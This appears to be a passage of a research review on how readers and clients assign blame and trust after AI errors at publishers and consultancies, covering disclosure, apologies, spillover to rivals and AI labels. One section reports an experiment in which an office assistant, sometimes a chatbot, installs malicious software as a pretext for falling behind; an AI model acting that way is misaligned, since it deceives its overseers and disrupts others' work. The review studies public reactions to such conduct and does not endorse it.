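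How often blame "leaked" away from the company depends on the baseline. Blame leaked in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%) when compared with moving everything to the company, and in 26 of 95 (27%) when compared with raising all shares in proportion. The user gained blame in 48 judgments by the first baseline and in 16 by the second. The experiment had no group that answered the same question twice, so some of these changes may be second thoughts.

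A newspaper or consultancy that uses ChatGPT is the user in this scheme, and OpenAI is the deployer. The results suggest that once people realize they can't punish the software, they will shift part of its blame to the organization that used it. An organization that runs a chatbot on its own website, as Air Canada did, is the deployer, and some of its blame may shift to its customers. But the jurors were assigning legal fault for scams and lost files, and did not say which companies they would trust afterward.

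### What could reconcile the results

The most convincing explanation is that blame depends on whether a person should have prevented the error and could have. Nguyen and colleagues draw on a theory by the psychologist Bertram Malle and others, who argue that people look for these two things when harm is unintentional. For each case, jurors said whether each party had contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. In the second round, among parties that had contributed unintentionally, the one that met more of these conditions received at least as much fault in 84% of 381 comparisons. If the shares of fault had been shuffled at random, this would have happened 58% of the time.

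On this account, a brand gets some leniency for an algorithm's error because nobody was obviously in a position to intervene. It should get little for an invented citation, because someone at the organization had a duty to check it and could have done so in minutes. A company that has advertised its careful human review may be blamed even more, because it has publicly accepted that duty. An error in a source should attract less blame if no ordinary check would have caught it.

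Severity probably matters too, but the evidence is mixed. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three experiments with 1,153 people on algorithms that make consequential decisions about people. Participants blamed the designers and users more when a decision seemed harmful or unfair, but blamed the AI barely more. How much they blamed the AI depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. The software would then be a poorer excuse for serious harm than for a trivial mistake.

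Yet in the loan experiments, the human's share of responsibility was about the same whether the team had falsified clients' finances or merely entered the wrong file numbers. Lima and colleagues measured how much people blamed each party, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues measured how they split a fixed 100 points. Serious harm could raise total blame without changing the split. But if it raises blame only for humans, their share should grow too, so the results still don't fully agree.

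The third factor is whether the organization presented the tool as human. The company lost more goodwill when its program was called Charles than when the same program had no name. A publisher that credits AI-written articles to an invented author with a portrait would therefore probably gain little by blaming the software later. Readers would also be angry about the deception.

No study has directly tested any of the three explanations on readers of an article or report with a known AI error. The advertisement and advice website experiments come closest, but both predate the common use of generative AI. The survey and the newsroom interviews cover current publishing, but neither compares an AI error with a human one. The rest of the evidence here comes from banking, driving, medicine and similar fields.

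### Admitting AI use before anyone else reveals it

Organizations can also decide whether to disclose AI use before an error occurs. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found that people who disclose AI use are trusted less as a result. The university describes the research in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after disclosure, and investors trusted firms 18% less when an advertisement disclosed AI use.

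The advertising experiment is the most similar to publishing text. Most of the others are about individuals at work, such as supervisors and analysts, and people may judge individuals differently from organizations.

Trust fell even when the disclosure was softened by saying that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it. People who often used AI themselves reacted the same way. Whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory made no difference, according to the newsletter of the journal that published the study (OBHDP, 2025). Schilke and Reimann argue that disclosure makes the work seem less legitimate, that is, less like the proper way to do the job.

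Being exposed by someone else damaged trust more than admitting AI use did. Schilke calls exposure "the worst possible outcome as far as trust is concerned", but Ober gives no figure for the additional loss. Without one, it is impossible to say when admitting AI use is better than staying silent.

An organization that cared only about trust would disclose its AI use if the loss from disclosure were smaller than the loss from exposure times the chance of exposure. Suppose disclosure reduces trust by 18% and exposure reduces it by twice as much. Disclosure is then the better choice only if the chance of exposure is above 50%. If the chance were 10%, exposure would have to reduce trust by more than 180%, which is impossible. So even if exposure is much worse than disclosure, an organization that expects not to be exposed has a reason to keep quiet.

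An AI error often reveals that an organization used AI, so a careless organization is more likely to be found out than a careful one. Unfortunately, this means the careful organization has less to gain from disclosing its AI use, even though it has less to be ashamed of.

In an article for The Conversation (2025), Schilke and Reimann write that the threat of exposure can motivate people to comply with a disclosure policy if the organization enforces it strictly, for example with AI detectors. But detectors are unreliable when used alone, as described earlier, so this could also falsely implicate people who did not use AI. Schilke and Reimann also suggest a workplace culture that treats AI use as normal, which they think could reduce the penalty for admitting it.

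These experiments concern AI use without a known error, so they cannot show whether readers are more forgiving of an error when the publisher has already told them it used AI. Disclosure might lower their expectations, or it might convince them that the publisher knew the risk and failed to check. Deloitte's disclosure in Australia doesn't help settle this, because it came after the errors were public.

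### Apologies and corrections afterward

Once an error is public, the organization has to decide whether to blame the tool or itself. Most experiments on this choice concern robots and chatbots that apologize to their users. In *AI Apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024) reviewed studies from 2020 to 2023 and found that comparisons between different kinds of apology were limited. Drawing on research into human apologies, they list accepting responsibility as one of the main components of an effective apology. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) cites earlier work that supports this, in which a robot that admitted "There was a failure in my speech module" kept more of its users' trust than one that blamed something outside itself.

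That example shows why the findings are hard to apply to publishers. When a robot blames its speech module, it accepts fault, because the module is part of the robot. A newspaper that says its AI tool invented a quotation could be accepting fault for its own equipment or shifting the blame to a software company. Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company when considering who was responsible, so readers may notice such differences. Ars Technica's editor avoided the ambiguity by calling the invented quotations a failure of the site's own standards.

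Hallucinations may also be harder to apologize for than other errors. *Who's Sorry Now* compared routine, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots. Participants clearly preferred some types over others when the chatbot had made a factual error or shown bias, but not when it had hallucinated. One participant contrasted mixing up a time zone with "making an entirely fictional article up".

Apologizing for an AI error might do more to calm anger than to rebuild a reputation for quality. Harland and colleagues describe an earlier study in which an apology made a robot likeable again but did less to restore belief in its intelligence. A publisher or consultancy needs people to believe that its work is accurate, and a sincere apology for not checking confirms that the work went out unchecked. However, experiments with robots are weak evidence of how people would respond to an organization's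 apology.

Research on ordinary news corrections gives little reason to expect a reward for honesty either. Nieman Lab describes a study in which participants trusted an outlet's reporting less after a correction, whether the outlet or someone else had posted it. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told the site, "you're going to take the hit anyway". Corrections by outsiders also taught people the correct facts less effectively than the outlet's own corrections did.

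This study examined published news, but not AI errors. Its result differs from Schilke and Reimann's finding that people lost more trust when others exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. This may be because someone who hides AI use looks deceptive, while a reporter who gets a fact wrong usually just looks mistaken. When outsiders discover an AI error, they discover both a mistake and an undisclosed use of AI, so a publisher that corrects the fact without mentioning the AI risks losing trust again when someone traces the error to it.

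## Whether the damage reaches other organizations and other uses of AI

The two views also differ on who bears the loss from an AI error. If outsiders lose trust in competitors as well, the organization that published the error may lose less, because a client who thinks every consultancy is equally careless has no reason to switch.

Researchers have good evidence that people generalize from one AI system to others. They know much less about whether an AI error at one newspaper or consultancy harms its rivals, and the best measurements of spillover between firms come from other industries.

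### How a crisis spreads

Wang and Laufer (2025), in *Managing spillover crises in the age of generative AI*, argue that damage spreads from one organization to another only when people readily connect the two (accessibility) and take the failure as a sign of how such organizations generally behave (diagnosticity). If a newspaper's printing plant burned down, readers might think of other newspapers but would have no reason to trust those newspapers less.

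People connect organizations more easily when those organizations share an industry, a type (such as charities), a home country or a marketing message. Companies that advertise themselves as driven by AI are especially easy to lump together, according to Wang and Laufer. On this model, large consultancies run a high risk because they sell similar services to similar clients and often promote their AI expertise.

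Wang and Laufer name five types of AI crisis that they consider likely to spread.

| Type of crisis | Example | Who else came under suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity or integrity | Sports Illustrated's invented reviewers | BuzzFeed and other media companies |
| Labor displacement | Levi Strauss's AI-generated fashion models | Target, Kohl's and Shein |
| Technical failure | A Cruise robotaxi that injured a pedestrian | Waymo and Zoox |
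| Data security and privacy | Samsung engineers who pasted confidential code into ChatGPT | Other technology companies |
| Discrimination or bias | An Amazon recruiting tool that marked down women | Other companies using hiring software |

Readers may see an invented source as a crisis of authenticity or as a technical failure. If they feel deceived, they may wonder what other newspapers are hiding. They may instead conclude that chatbots make things up and doubt any organization that uses one.

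These cases illustrate spillover, but Wang and Laufer give no figures for how much trust or business the other organizations lost. They also chose cases in which criticism spread, so the list can't show how often it stays with one organization. Some of the criticism may have been about an organization's own conduct rather than guilt by association. BuzzFeed was using AI itself, so journalists had a reason to look into it whatever Sports Illustrated had done. Wang and Laufer also write that the share prices of Waymo and Zoox fell after the Cruise accident, which can't be right, because both were subsidiaries with no listed shares of their own.

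They advise an organization at risk to explain how it differs from the one in trouble and to support this with evidence such as technical documents or outside endorsements. When the facial recognition company Clearview AI suffered a data breach in 2020, Bank of America could simply say that it had never been a client. A newspaper that uses AI has a harder job, because it has to convince readers that it checks the output more carefully than the newspaper in trouble did.

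### Why one algorithm's failure counts against others

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) provides the best evidence on whether people generalize from one AI system to another. It reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. In one, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose state-funded care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The ratings averaged 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

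Longoni and colleagues found the same pattern across several government services. In the table, the effect size is the gap between the two ratings divided by the typical spread of people's answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| What the first algorithm or person got wrong | Participants | Expected failure of another algorithm | Expected failure of another person | Effect size |
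|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security (nationally representative sample) | 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Benefit fraud checks (technology workers) | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Social security (study of discomfort with technology) | 400 | 4.69 | 4.23 | 0.32 |
| Disability benefits (study of human oversight) | 304 | 5.39 | 4.60 | 0.59 |
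| Disability benefits (study of willingness to apply) | 299 | 5.32 | 4.77 | 0.35 |
| Aid to families | 201 | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| Consumer complaints | 200 | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |
| Unemployment benefits (study of brands) | 299 | 5.14 | 4.46 | 0.52 |
| Monitoring of child abuse | 200 | 5.42 | 4.45 | 0.99 |

Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see AI systems as alike, much as they see members of an unfamiliar group. Participants in the 502-person study rated how similar the algorithms or employees doing such work around the country were to one another. Algorithms scored 5.60 and employees 4.46. This difference in perceived similarity statistically accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67 points by which participants expected more failure from a second algorithm.

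Ignorance of the technology does not seem to be the cause. Participants who did well on a 16-question quiz about AI and algorithms generalized just as much as those who did badly, and the technology workers showed the usual gap too.

A further study tested the explanation more directly. Some of its 403 participants read that states buy their algorithms from different contractors, so the algorithms have very little in common. These participants expected about as much failure from a second algorithm (4.64) as from a second person (4.45). Participants who did not read this gave ratings of 5.28 for the algorithm and 4.39 for the person. If people had simply disliked algorithms, telling them that the algorithms differed should not have closed the gap.

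Everyone in these comparisons had read about a failure, so the results show that people expect worse of a second algorithm than of a second person, but not how much the news story lowered their opinion of either. The fall from 5.28 to 4.64 does suggest that part of the suspicion came from generalizing.

The studies also predate ChatGPT and concern government decisions with a clear right answer. People who now choose between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may see AI systems as less alike. If so, they would generalize less from one system to another than the participants did.

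### When people stop generalizing

Human oversight removed the effect. The 304 participants in the oversight study read about a failure in Michigan and then rated a system in Ohio. After an algorithm failed in Michigan, they rated an Ohio algorithm 5.39 if it would make the final decision, but only 4.30 if it would assist a person who made it. The 4.30 rating was about the same as the rating for a human in Ohio after a human failed in Michigan (4.60).

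In the experiment on faulty cruise control described earlier, a company that promised more supervision by managers did worse after an algorithm's error than after an employee's. This is compatible with the Ohio result, because the company had caused the harm, whereas Ohio had done nothing wrong. Promising human oversight may protect an organization better when it is not at fault.

Having a human decision-maker might protect publishers less than it protected Ohio. Participants had no reason to think that anyone had supervised Michigan's algorithm, so having one set Ohio apart. But many AI errors that reach print got past someone whose job was to catch them, and readers who know this may not be reassured that another newspaper has editors.

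Some people also generalize more than others. In the study of 400 people, the gap grew with participants' discomfort with new technology, and it was statistically significant only among those who scored above 3.17 on a five-point discomfort scale. The average score was 3.41. An AI error at one newspaper may therefore do little to change how people who are comfortable with new technology see AI at another.

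Longoni and colleagues also compared algorithms with brands, the closest they came to the situation of a rival publisher. They asked 299 people about a scandal over wrongly calculated benefits. People who read about an algorithm's failure gave another algorithm a rating of 5.14, while those who read about a brand's failure gave another brand 4.21. The rating for another person was 4.46, not significantly different from the rating for a brand.

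Participants thought people, not algorithms, had made most of the decisions behind the brand's scandal. According to Longoni and colleagues' theory, a scandal should spread further if the public attributes it to an algorithm. But no participant read about a brand whose algorithm had failed, as happens when a consultancy publishes an AI error.

### What the suspicion costs organizations that use AI

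People may rate an organization lower in a survey without changing their behavior, so Longoni and colleagues also asked whether people would still use public services. Participants imagined needing help from an agency in their own state that used either an algorithm or a person, like the one that had failed elsewhere. They rated their reluctance to apply from 1 to 7.

| Service | Reluctance when the agency used an algorithm | Reluctance when the agency used a person |
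|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 3.15 | 2.63 |
| Aid to families | 3.97 | 2.93 |
| Consumer protection | 4.36 | 3.56 |

In a study of 200 people, an algorithm's failure reduced trust in another organization more than a person's failure did. Participants read that either an algorithm or a person working for the police in one county had failed at monitoring and preventing child abuse. They then rated how much they would trust a police department in another state that used the same method. Trust averaged 2.52 out of 7 for the department that used an algorithm and 4.02 for the one that relied on a person.

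Spillover explains only part of this. The expectation that the second algorithm would fail accounted for about 25 to 30% of the extra reluctance to apply for services. Much of the rest may reflect a dislike of having an algorithm decide one's benefits, which people could feel without hearing of any failure. The police study has the same problem, since many people would object to leaving child abuse cases to an algorithm, however well it worked.

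### Whether people judge humans the same way

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) included a group that read about no wrongdoing, which the earlier studies lacked. In one experiment, 720 people read about an office assistant that was either a chatbot or a human. In some versions, the assistant downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, which disrupted everyone else's work. In others, it installed ordinary software. Participants then rated how likely chatbot assistants, or human assistants, in general were to behave immorally.

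The sabotage raised the rating of chatbot assistants from 2.74 to 3.93 out of 7, where higher is worse, and the rating of human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between the two increases was not significant. People thus held one assistant's behavior against all assistants, whether that assistant was a chatbot or a human.

The result changed in another experiment with 684 people, in which the assistant was named Ezal and participants rated AIs and humans in general. Sabotage by an AI raised the immorality rating of AIs from 2.51 to 3.61. Sabotage by a human barely changed the rating of humans, from 4.05 to 4.15. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see humanity as too varied to judge by one person, but still see AIs as largely alike.

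"Double standard" is a slightly misleading name, because even after reading about the sabotage, participants thought AIs were less likely than humans to behave immorally. Their opinion of AIs fell further than their opinion of humans, but it started higher.

The more useful finding for newspapers and consultancies is that human assistants suffered for what one of them had done. Journalists and management consultants are also fairly narrow occupational groups, so a scandal might spread among them even if readers blamed a person rather than the software. However, Ezal and the unnamed assistant did harm on purpose, whereas an organization that fails to check a footnote is careless. People may be less willing to assume that everyone in a profession is equally careless.

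### How far a bad impression travels between tasks

An organization may use AI for several tasks, such as transcribing interviews, checking grammar and summarizing documents. If it publishes a quotation that one tool invented, readers may start to doubt its other uses of AI. Researchers have run experiments on a similar question, but their participants used an AI system themselves.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people the same AI assistant for three tasks of ten questions each. Its scripted answers were right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. After each question, participants learned whether the AI had been right and estimated how likely it was to be right on the next one.

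Participants carried part of their opinion of the AI into each new task. For every 10 points higher someone rated the AI at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. A bad experience that lowered someone's rating by 40 points would therefore lower their starting rating on the next task by roughly 12 to 17 points. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since a system that is error-prone at one task may well be error-prone at another.

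Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy on the previous task carried over, but its actual accuracy had no separate effect once the researchers accounted for those beliefs. This could be bad for publishers, because readers form their impression from the errors that make the news and never see the thousands of correct sentences an AI tool may have helped write.

Other experiments suggest that people react fairly mildly to AI errors. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool drawing ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

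If the demonstrations were a good guide, the tool's value to a user fell from 45 cents to 25 cents as the number of errors rose from one to five, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Bids may have fallen less because participants had to write their own instructions, so success also depended on their skill. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. This is some evidence against the idea that elementary mistakes, such as citing a nonexistent paper, damage confidence more than sophisticated ones.

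*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) shows how easy it is to mistake differences between people for spillover. Participants stated a belief, received an AI's recommendation and could then revise the belief. When the AI contradicted someone who was almost certain and who then barely moved, the researchers took this as a sign that the person saw an obvious mistake. Participants revised their beliefs on 10.7% of the tasks that came right after such a case, compared with 22.0% of other tasks. But the difference shrank to 0.7 percentage points, and was no longer significant, once the researchers accounted for differences between participants, how far into the experiment they were and how the recommendations varied. Most of the apparent spillover probably came from people who tended to ignore the AI anyway. Movement toward the AI's recommendation, one of three measures, still fell by a small but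 significant amount.

All three experiments followed one AI system from task to task. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) tested whether one algorithm's poor performance puts people off unrelated algorithms, and Biswas and colleagues report that it did. This supports Longoni and colleagues' finding with evidence from people who had used the algorithms themselves, not just read about them.

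Human errors seem less likely to damage trust in AI. In the ultrasound experiment by Kim and colleagues, the technician's mistakes did not significantly lower trust in the AI. A newspaper that convinces readers its reporter was at fault might therefore protect trust in its other uses of AI, though this would harm the reporter.

### What happens to rival firms in other industries

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had used software to cheat on diesel emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the scandal reduced the value consumers placed on other German manufacturers' cars by an average of $2,057 each. Those manufacturers' annual sales fell by 34.6%.

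These are large losses for firms with well-known names of their own. They also fit Wang and Laufer's model, in which people connect companies more easily when they share a home country. Many buyers presumably associated German cars with good engineering, and a German manufacturer had just used its engineering to deceive them.

Bachmann and colleagues combined a model of consumer demand with difference-in-differences, which compares the change at affected firms with the change at similar firms that the event should not have affected. This method can exaggerate a loss if the comparison firms benefit from the event. Someone who still needed a car but no longer wanted a German one would have bought from another country's manufacturer, so the scandal may well have helped some rivals while harming others.

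The accounting industry provides a clearer example of rivals gaining. Arthur Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and the auditor of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2002, a court convicted Andersen of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but by then the firm had given up auditing and its clients had moved, mostly to the other four large firms, including Deloitte and KPMG.

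Listed companies had to hire an auditor, so Andersen's clients could not simply stop using auditors. But nobody has to commission a policy report or subscribe to a newspaper. A ministry that loses faith in consultants can have its own staff do the work, in which case no rival gains. Andersen's competitors also faced some consequences, because Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with a law that put every auditor of listed companies under a new regulator.

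Rivals are most likely to suffer when the scandal concerns something typical of the whole industry. Longoni and colleagues give the example of a scandal over Burger King's hamburger meat that lowers people's opinion of its competitor Wendy's. Citations are similarly typical of consultants' reports, so an invented source seems more likely to harm other consultancies than, say, an executive's expenses scandal would.

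Several companies can also share the fault. Longoni and colleagues describe how the retailer Best Buy used an outside company's algorithm that wrongly banned customers from returning goods. The resulting lawsuit named Best Buy and other retailers that had automated their refund policies. Similarly, the Philadelphia Inquirer printed the same list of invented books as the Chicago Sun-Times. Readers who trusted the Inquirer less were reacting to its own mistake, not to spillover from the Sun-Times.

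### What rival publishers and consultancies can expect

The evidence is fairly strong that people hold one AI system's failure against other AI systems. Experiments by different researchers found this effect for both errors and deliberate harm. The size of the effect in publishing is unknown, because participants judged benefit calculators and office assistants, not articles or reports.

The idea that an AI error at one publisher or consultancy damages its rivals is still an inference from research on cars and human assistants and from a brand study that left out AI. None of these experiments asked people what they thought of one newspaper after an AI error at another. To find out, researchers could show some readers an AI error in one newspaper, others a human error there and others no error, and then ask everyone how much they trust a second newspaper. They would also need to vary whether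 the second newspaper uses AI, to distinguish distrust of newspapers from distrust of AI.

Until someone does this, the safest guess, based on Tirole's theory of collective reputation, is that well-known outlets have the least to fear, freelancers and lesser-known outlets have the most, and consultancies fall in between. Newfoundland and Labrador's new terms for bidders affected Deloitte's competitors, but one government's decision is weak evidence of how clients in general react.

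If people mainly generalize from a newspaper's AI errors to other uses of AI, the scandal could hurt competitors that readers know use AI, even if they use it carefully. It could help competitors that readers believe don't use AI.

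## How audiences react to AI labels when no error is known

A newspaper can also disclose its use of AI by labeling its articles. If the labels make readers trust it less, this openness will harm a careful publisher even though it has published nothing false.

Since 2023, researchers have shown people the same article, headline or picture with and without an AI label. Most have found that labels reduce trust. The loss is usually small and depends on what readers think the label means.

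### The early experiments

*Or they could just not use it?* reports one of the first such experiments, which Toff and Simon ran in 2023. They took three articles written by an automated news system, on the film Barbie, a summit of world leaders and a criminal investigation into Hunter Biden. Each of 1,483 Americans read one article, attributed to an invented outlet called Intelligent Press. Some saw a label disclosing that the outlet had used AI to generate the article, some saw a list of the article's sources, and others saw both or neither.

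People who saw the AI label gave the outlet an average trust rating of 5.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 among those who did not. But both groups gave the article itself similar ratings for accuracy and fairness.

The label mattered most to people who already trusted the news and who knew how journalists work. It made no difference to those who didn't trust the news at all, perhaps because they had little trust to lose. A publisher's most loyal readers may therefore react worst to a label.

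The list of sources largely prevented the loss. It may have reassured readers that the AI had worked from real reporting, or that they could check the article themselves. This is encouraging for publishers that verify AI output, because they can show readers some evidence of their checks. But the experiment doesn't show that anyone opened the sources, and readers rarely do, so invented sources might be just as reassuring until someone clicked on one.

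The outlet's name may have made the label look less harmful than it is. Among people who saw no label and left a comment, 18.6% mentioned AI, and Toff and Simon suspect that the word "Intelligent" in the name made them think of it.

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, compared AI labels with warnings that a headline was false. They showed nearly 2,000 Americans 16 headlines, half of them true and half written by ChatGPT. Participants rated either the headlines' accuracy or their own willingness to share them. An AI label lowered these ratings by 2.66 percentage points, and a "false" label by 9.33. Readers were suspicious of headlines labeled as AI-generated but did not treat them as false.

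The AI label had a similar negative effect on true and false headlines, and on headlines written by people. Poor writing can't explain this, since participants rated ChatGPT's headlines as slightly more accurate than the human ones when they saw no labels.

Altay and Gilardi then ran a second experiment, with about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, to find out what readers thought the label meant. Some participants read that AI had only polished a journalist's text, some that it had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, and others that it had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label had no significant effect after either of the milder explanations. After the strongest one, its negative effect was about as large as with no explanation. Readers who see an unexplained label therefore seem to assume that AI produced the whole article, and they mark down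 a publisher that used AI only for editing as if it had done so.

Both of these studies recruited volunteers from an online panel, but *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a random sample of 3,861 British adults. In mid-2024, the researchers showed each person an article about universal basic income on a page that looked like BBC News. Half the sample saw a line at the end stating that ChatGPT had generated the article. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or 4.1% of the scale's range. Interest in the policy also fell slightly, but support for it did not.

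Half of the participants had first read a short explanation of generative AI, which mentioned that news sites had started using it. Wang and colleagues expected the explanation to make the label more damaging, but it made the label less damaging. Their estimates imply that the label lowered scores by roughly 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation and 0.08 among those who had. If unfamiliarity was the problem, the penalty should have shrunk as more people got used to AI, but newer studies still find one.

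### Labels on real news stories

Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes a trial that the organization ran with Toff in ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland. Trusting News helps journalists earn their audiences' trust, and in its earlier research, 94% of people had said they wanted journalists to be open about using AI. The newsrooms labeled stories they had produced with some help from AI, and each label invited readers to take a survey.

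After reading a label, 42% of respondents said they were less likely to trust the story, and 30% said they were more likely to. Yet more respondents felt positive about the information in the labels (47%) than negative (32%). Readers may welcome a newspaper's disclosure that it used AI and still wish it hadn't used it.

The 42% figure probably overstates the damage, because the people who answered had read a notice about AI and then chosen to fill in a survey about it. They were also unusual in that about 80% had a university degree, 92% were white, and 30% thought news organizations should never use AI.

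The survey also relied on people's own reports of whether their trust had changed, which are not always accurate, and had no comparison group that read the same story unlabeled. Respondents who distrusted the news media were especially likely to report a loss of trust, but the most distrustful participants in Toff and Simon's experiment showed no loss. Someone who would never have believed the story can still tick "less likely" to show disapproval of AI.

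Trusting News and Toff therefore also ran two experiments on a broader sample of Americans. One attributed stories to an invented outlet and varied how the outlet had used AI. Readers trusted the outlet slightly less if it had used AI to transcribe interviews or analyze documents. That drop was statistically significant, but the drop when AI had written the first draft was not. This is surprising, because drafting leaves much more to AI than transcribing does, and the pattern may be partly due to chance.

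The other experiment used real articles from Swiss Info and USA Today. Neither the labels on AI summaries nor those on AI translations significantly reduced trust. Trusting News suggests several possible reasons, including the outlets' familiar names, a link to each outlet's AI policy, and uses of AI that seem fairly harmless. The experiment can't show which of these mattered because they all changed at once.

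More than 80% of readers noticed a label at the bottom of the article or beside it, but only 44% noticed one that appeared when they moved the cursor over an icon. For translations the figure was 26%. Trusting News thinks a label that readers have to click on might be a "happy medium", because it offers the information without attracting unwanted attention. But such a label would protect trust largely by leaving most readers uninformed, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of labels.

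### How much to say, and in which words

In the Trusting News experiment with the invented outlet, readers had more confidence in the outlet when its label explained how it had used AI than when the label was short. Their confidence was higher again when the label mentioned human review, and higher still when it also gave a reason for using AI. But even this label recovered only part of the confidence the outlet lost by mentioning AI. Readers had the most confidence when there was no label or when the label said the outlet had not used AI.

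Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about detail. They recruited 40 people around a research institute and analyzed the answers of the 34 who had noticed the labels. Each participant read three sets of four short articles and decided after each set whether to subscribe to the invented outlet behind it. The first set had no labels. The other two had one-line labels for one group of participants and detailed labels for the other.

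In a study by Prajod and colleagues, participants chose to subscribe 50% of the time without AI labels, 44% with one-line labels and 28% with detailed labels. Yet when the researchers showed everyone both kinds of label, 22 of the 34 participants said they preferred the detailed ones.

This is weak evidence against detailed labels. The difference between 50% and 28% fell just short of statistical significance overall and was significant only for articles that AI had largely written. Everyone also saw the unlabeled articles first, so some may have become bored or more critical by the time the labels appeared.

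The detailed labels also disclosed more AI use. For lightly edited articles, the one-line version mentioned only that AI had added "an extra layer to the editing process", while the detailed version listed help with structure, language and fact-checking. Altay and Gilardi's participants were reassured to learn that AI had done less than they feared, but Prajod and colleagues' participants may have learned that it had done more. If so, detail helps a publisher that has used AI lightly and hurts one that has used it heavily.

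In *Are all uses of AI created equal?* (2026), Patrick Merle of Florida State University and two colleagues tested how the wording of an AI label affects a story's credibility. They showed 415 Americans a short fashion story, either from Reuters or on a marketing company's blog, labeled "AI-generated", "AI-assisted" or "AI-influenced", with a footnote explaining the terms. The story's credibility averaged 3.85 out of 7 when the label read "generated", 4.41 for "assisted" and 5.03 for "influenced". The researchers were surprised that participants' knowledge of AI mattered so little, according to Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure*.

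A gap of more than a point is large compared with the other results here. However, the experiment excluded anyone who could not remember which label they had seen, and ordinary readers often overlook labels. It also had no unlabeled version, so it can't show whether even "influenced" hurts a publisher. Although "influenced" was the most popular label, it implies that a person wrote the story, so putting it on a story that AI wrote would be another false statement under the publisher's name.

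The reason for using AI may also matter. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper on social media labels, summarizes Li and Lu's study of AI-generated news pictures. Readers reacted better when the publisher said it used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it used AI to save money.

Any AI label seems to risk some loss of trust, whatever its wording or the task AI was used for. In a preprint, *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026) tested disclosures for a range of newsroom tasks on 683 people. They used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an item at random to measure how much each one matters. Every disclosure made the news seem less trustworthy, though by varying amounts. The effects also depended on readers' politics and on what they knew and thought about AI.

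### An AI picture next to a real article

Most of these studies asked people for their opinions, but Adena and colleagues also gave them a decision to make. They showed 2,870 UK adults a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. Half saw the article with the original news agency photograph, and half saw it with a close imitation made with the image generator DALL·E. Some people in each half also saw a line stating where the picture came from.

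Participants knew from the start that they could later request the website's free weekly newsletter. They chose whether to do so after reading the article and before the researchers asked whether they thought the picture was AI-generated. The table shows the results, with the last two columns calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| Picture | Thought it was AI-made | Asked for newsletter, everyone | Asked for newsletter, thought picture was real | Asked for newsletter, thought picture was AI-made |
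|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% | 41% | 31% |
| Photograph, agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% | 42% | 36% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% | 42% | 31% |
| AI image, AI label | 51.6% | 37.2% | 41% | 33% |

Neither the AI image nor the label significantly changed how many people asked for the newsletter. The study was large enough to rule out an average loss of more than about 8 percentage points, but it could have missed a loss of 2 or 3.

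One reason for the small effect is that participants were very bad at telling whether an image was AI-made. Almost half thought the uncredited photograph was. Only 51.6% said the AI image was AI-generated when it was labeled as such, even though participants spent more than a minute and a half on the page.

People who thought the picture was AI-made were about 10 points less likely to want the newsletter when there was no credit or label, and 6 to 8 points less likely when there was one. This was true even of people looking at the real photograph.

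Adena and colleagues also divide participants by whether they were right about the picture. The AI image increased newsletter requests by about 10 points among those who were wrong and reduced them by about the same amount among those who were right. This split again compares trusting readers with suspicious ones, because people who were wrong about the AI image thought it was real, while people who were wrong about the photograph thought it was AI-made. It therefore doesn't show that AI images attract readers who fail to notice them. Among people who thought their picture was real, 41% or 42% wanted the newsletter, whichever picture they had seen.

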